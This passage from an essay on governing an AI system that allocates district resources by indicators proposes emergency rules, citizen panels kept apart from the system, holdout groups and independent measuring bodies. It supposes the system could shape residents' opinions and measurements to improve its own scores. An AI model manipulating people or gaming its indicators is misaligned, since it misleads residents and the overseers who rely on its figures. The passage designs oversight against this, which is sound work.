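The last rule deals with emergencies. If inspectors find that a school has invented half its pupils, the district should be able to suspend enrolment payments without waiting for the next review. This stops the damage, and because a suspension doesn't give anyone a more convenient indicator, people have little reason to fake an emergency.

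The drawback is that the core is hard to change. If its designers have left out something that matters to a minority, such as access to sacred land, that minority has to wait for a review and then win a vote. Constitutions have the same drawback, and most countries accept it for the sake of stability. It is less acceptable in the district, where the designers may be a few officials and a software company, so residents should help choose the original core before the system starts running.

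### Deliberation without the system

The reviews need residents whose opinions the system hasn't shaped. The district could draw a panel by lot, pay the members, and let them question witnesses over several weekends with human facilitators. Ireland used a similar method from 2016 to 2018, when an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chairperson considered abortion, among other subjects. Its recommendations on abortion led to a referendum, which voters approved. A panel like this would have time to think and would hear both sides, and the system couldn't tailor its arguments to particular members before the draw.

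Keeping AI out altogether may deprive the panel of useful help. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, found that participants preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators. But that mediator gained nothing from the group's conclusion, whereas the district's system is scored on the indicators the panel would choose. A separate system, run by a body with no stake in the result, could reasonably help summarize the discussion.

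A ban during the sessions also doesn't undo the effect of years of earlier messages. To check for that effect, the district could compare residents in general with those the system never contacts, the same group that helps to detect influence on surveys. If most residents support a proposal but it lacks majority support in this group, the panel should treat the difference as a warning and postpone the change. The comparison will understate the influence because the two groups talk to each other. It also can't correct preferences that adapted to poverty long before the system arrived, which is another reason to keep a core of indicators that is hard to remove.

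### Keeping the operator away from the measurements

The three cases suggest that a separate measuring body needs a director with a fixed term, whom the government can remove only if it publishes its evidence for doing so. The body also needs a permanent record of every change to the data after the first calculation, which would have made the alterations to China's figures easier to find. Finally, a second body needs full access to the data and the right to disagree in public, as CONEVAL did in 2016.

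In the district, the measuring body would have to be independent of both the government and the operator. The officials who bought the system will want to show that it works, so they may welcome figures that overstate its results. Gujarat's central fund for pollution auditors is a partial model. But if the same ministry pays for the AI system and controls the fund, the auditors could still lose next year's budget over an unwelcome report. A budget that the legislature fixes for several years would protect them better.

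Software can undermine the separation too. The UN expert group welcomes AI-assisted data processing as a way to fill gaps, and a poorly funded statistics office may have few other ways to produce figures every year. If the office bought its software from the company that operates the district's system, both systems could make the same errors. For example, if both classified crowded homes as adequate housing, the district's system could direct repairs to the wrong streets, and the office's figures could then show the housing problem as solved. The statistics office should use a different supplier and send interviewers to a random sample of homes to check the results.
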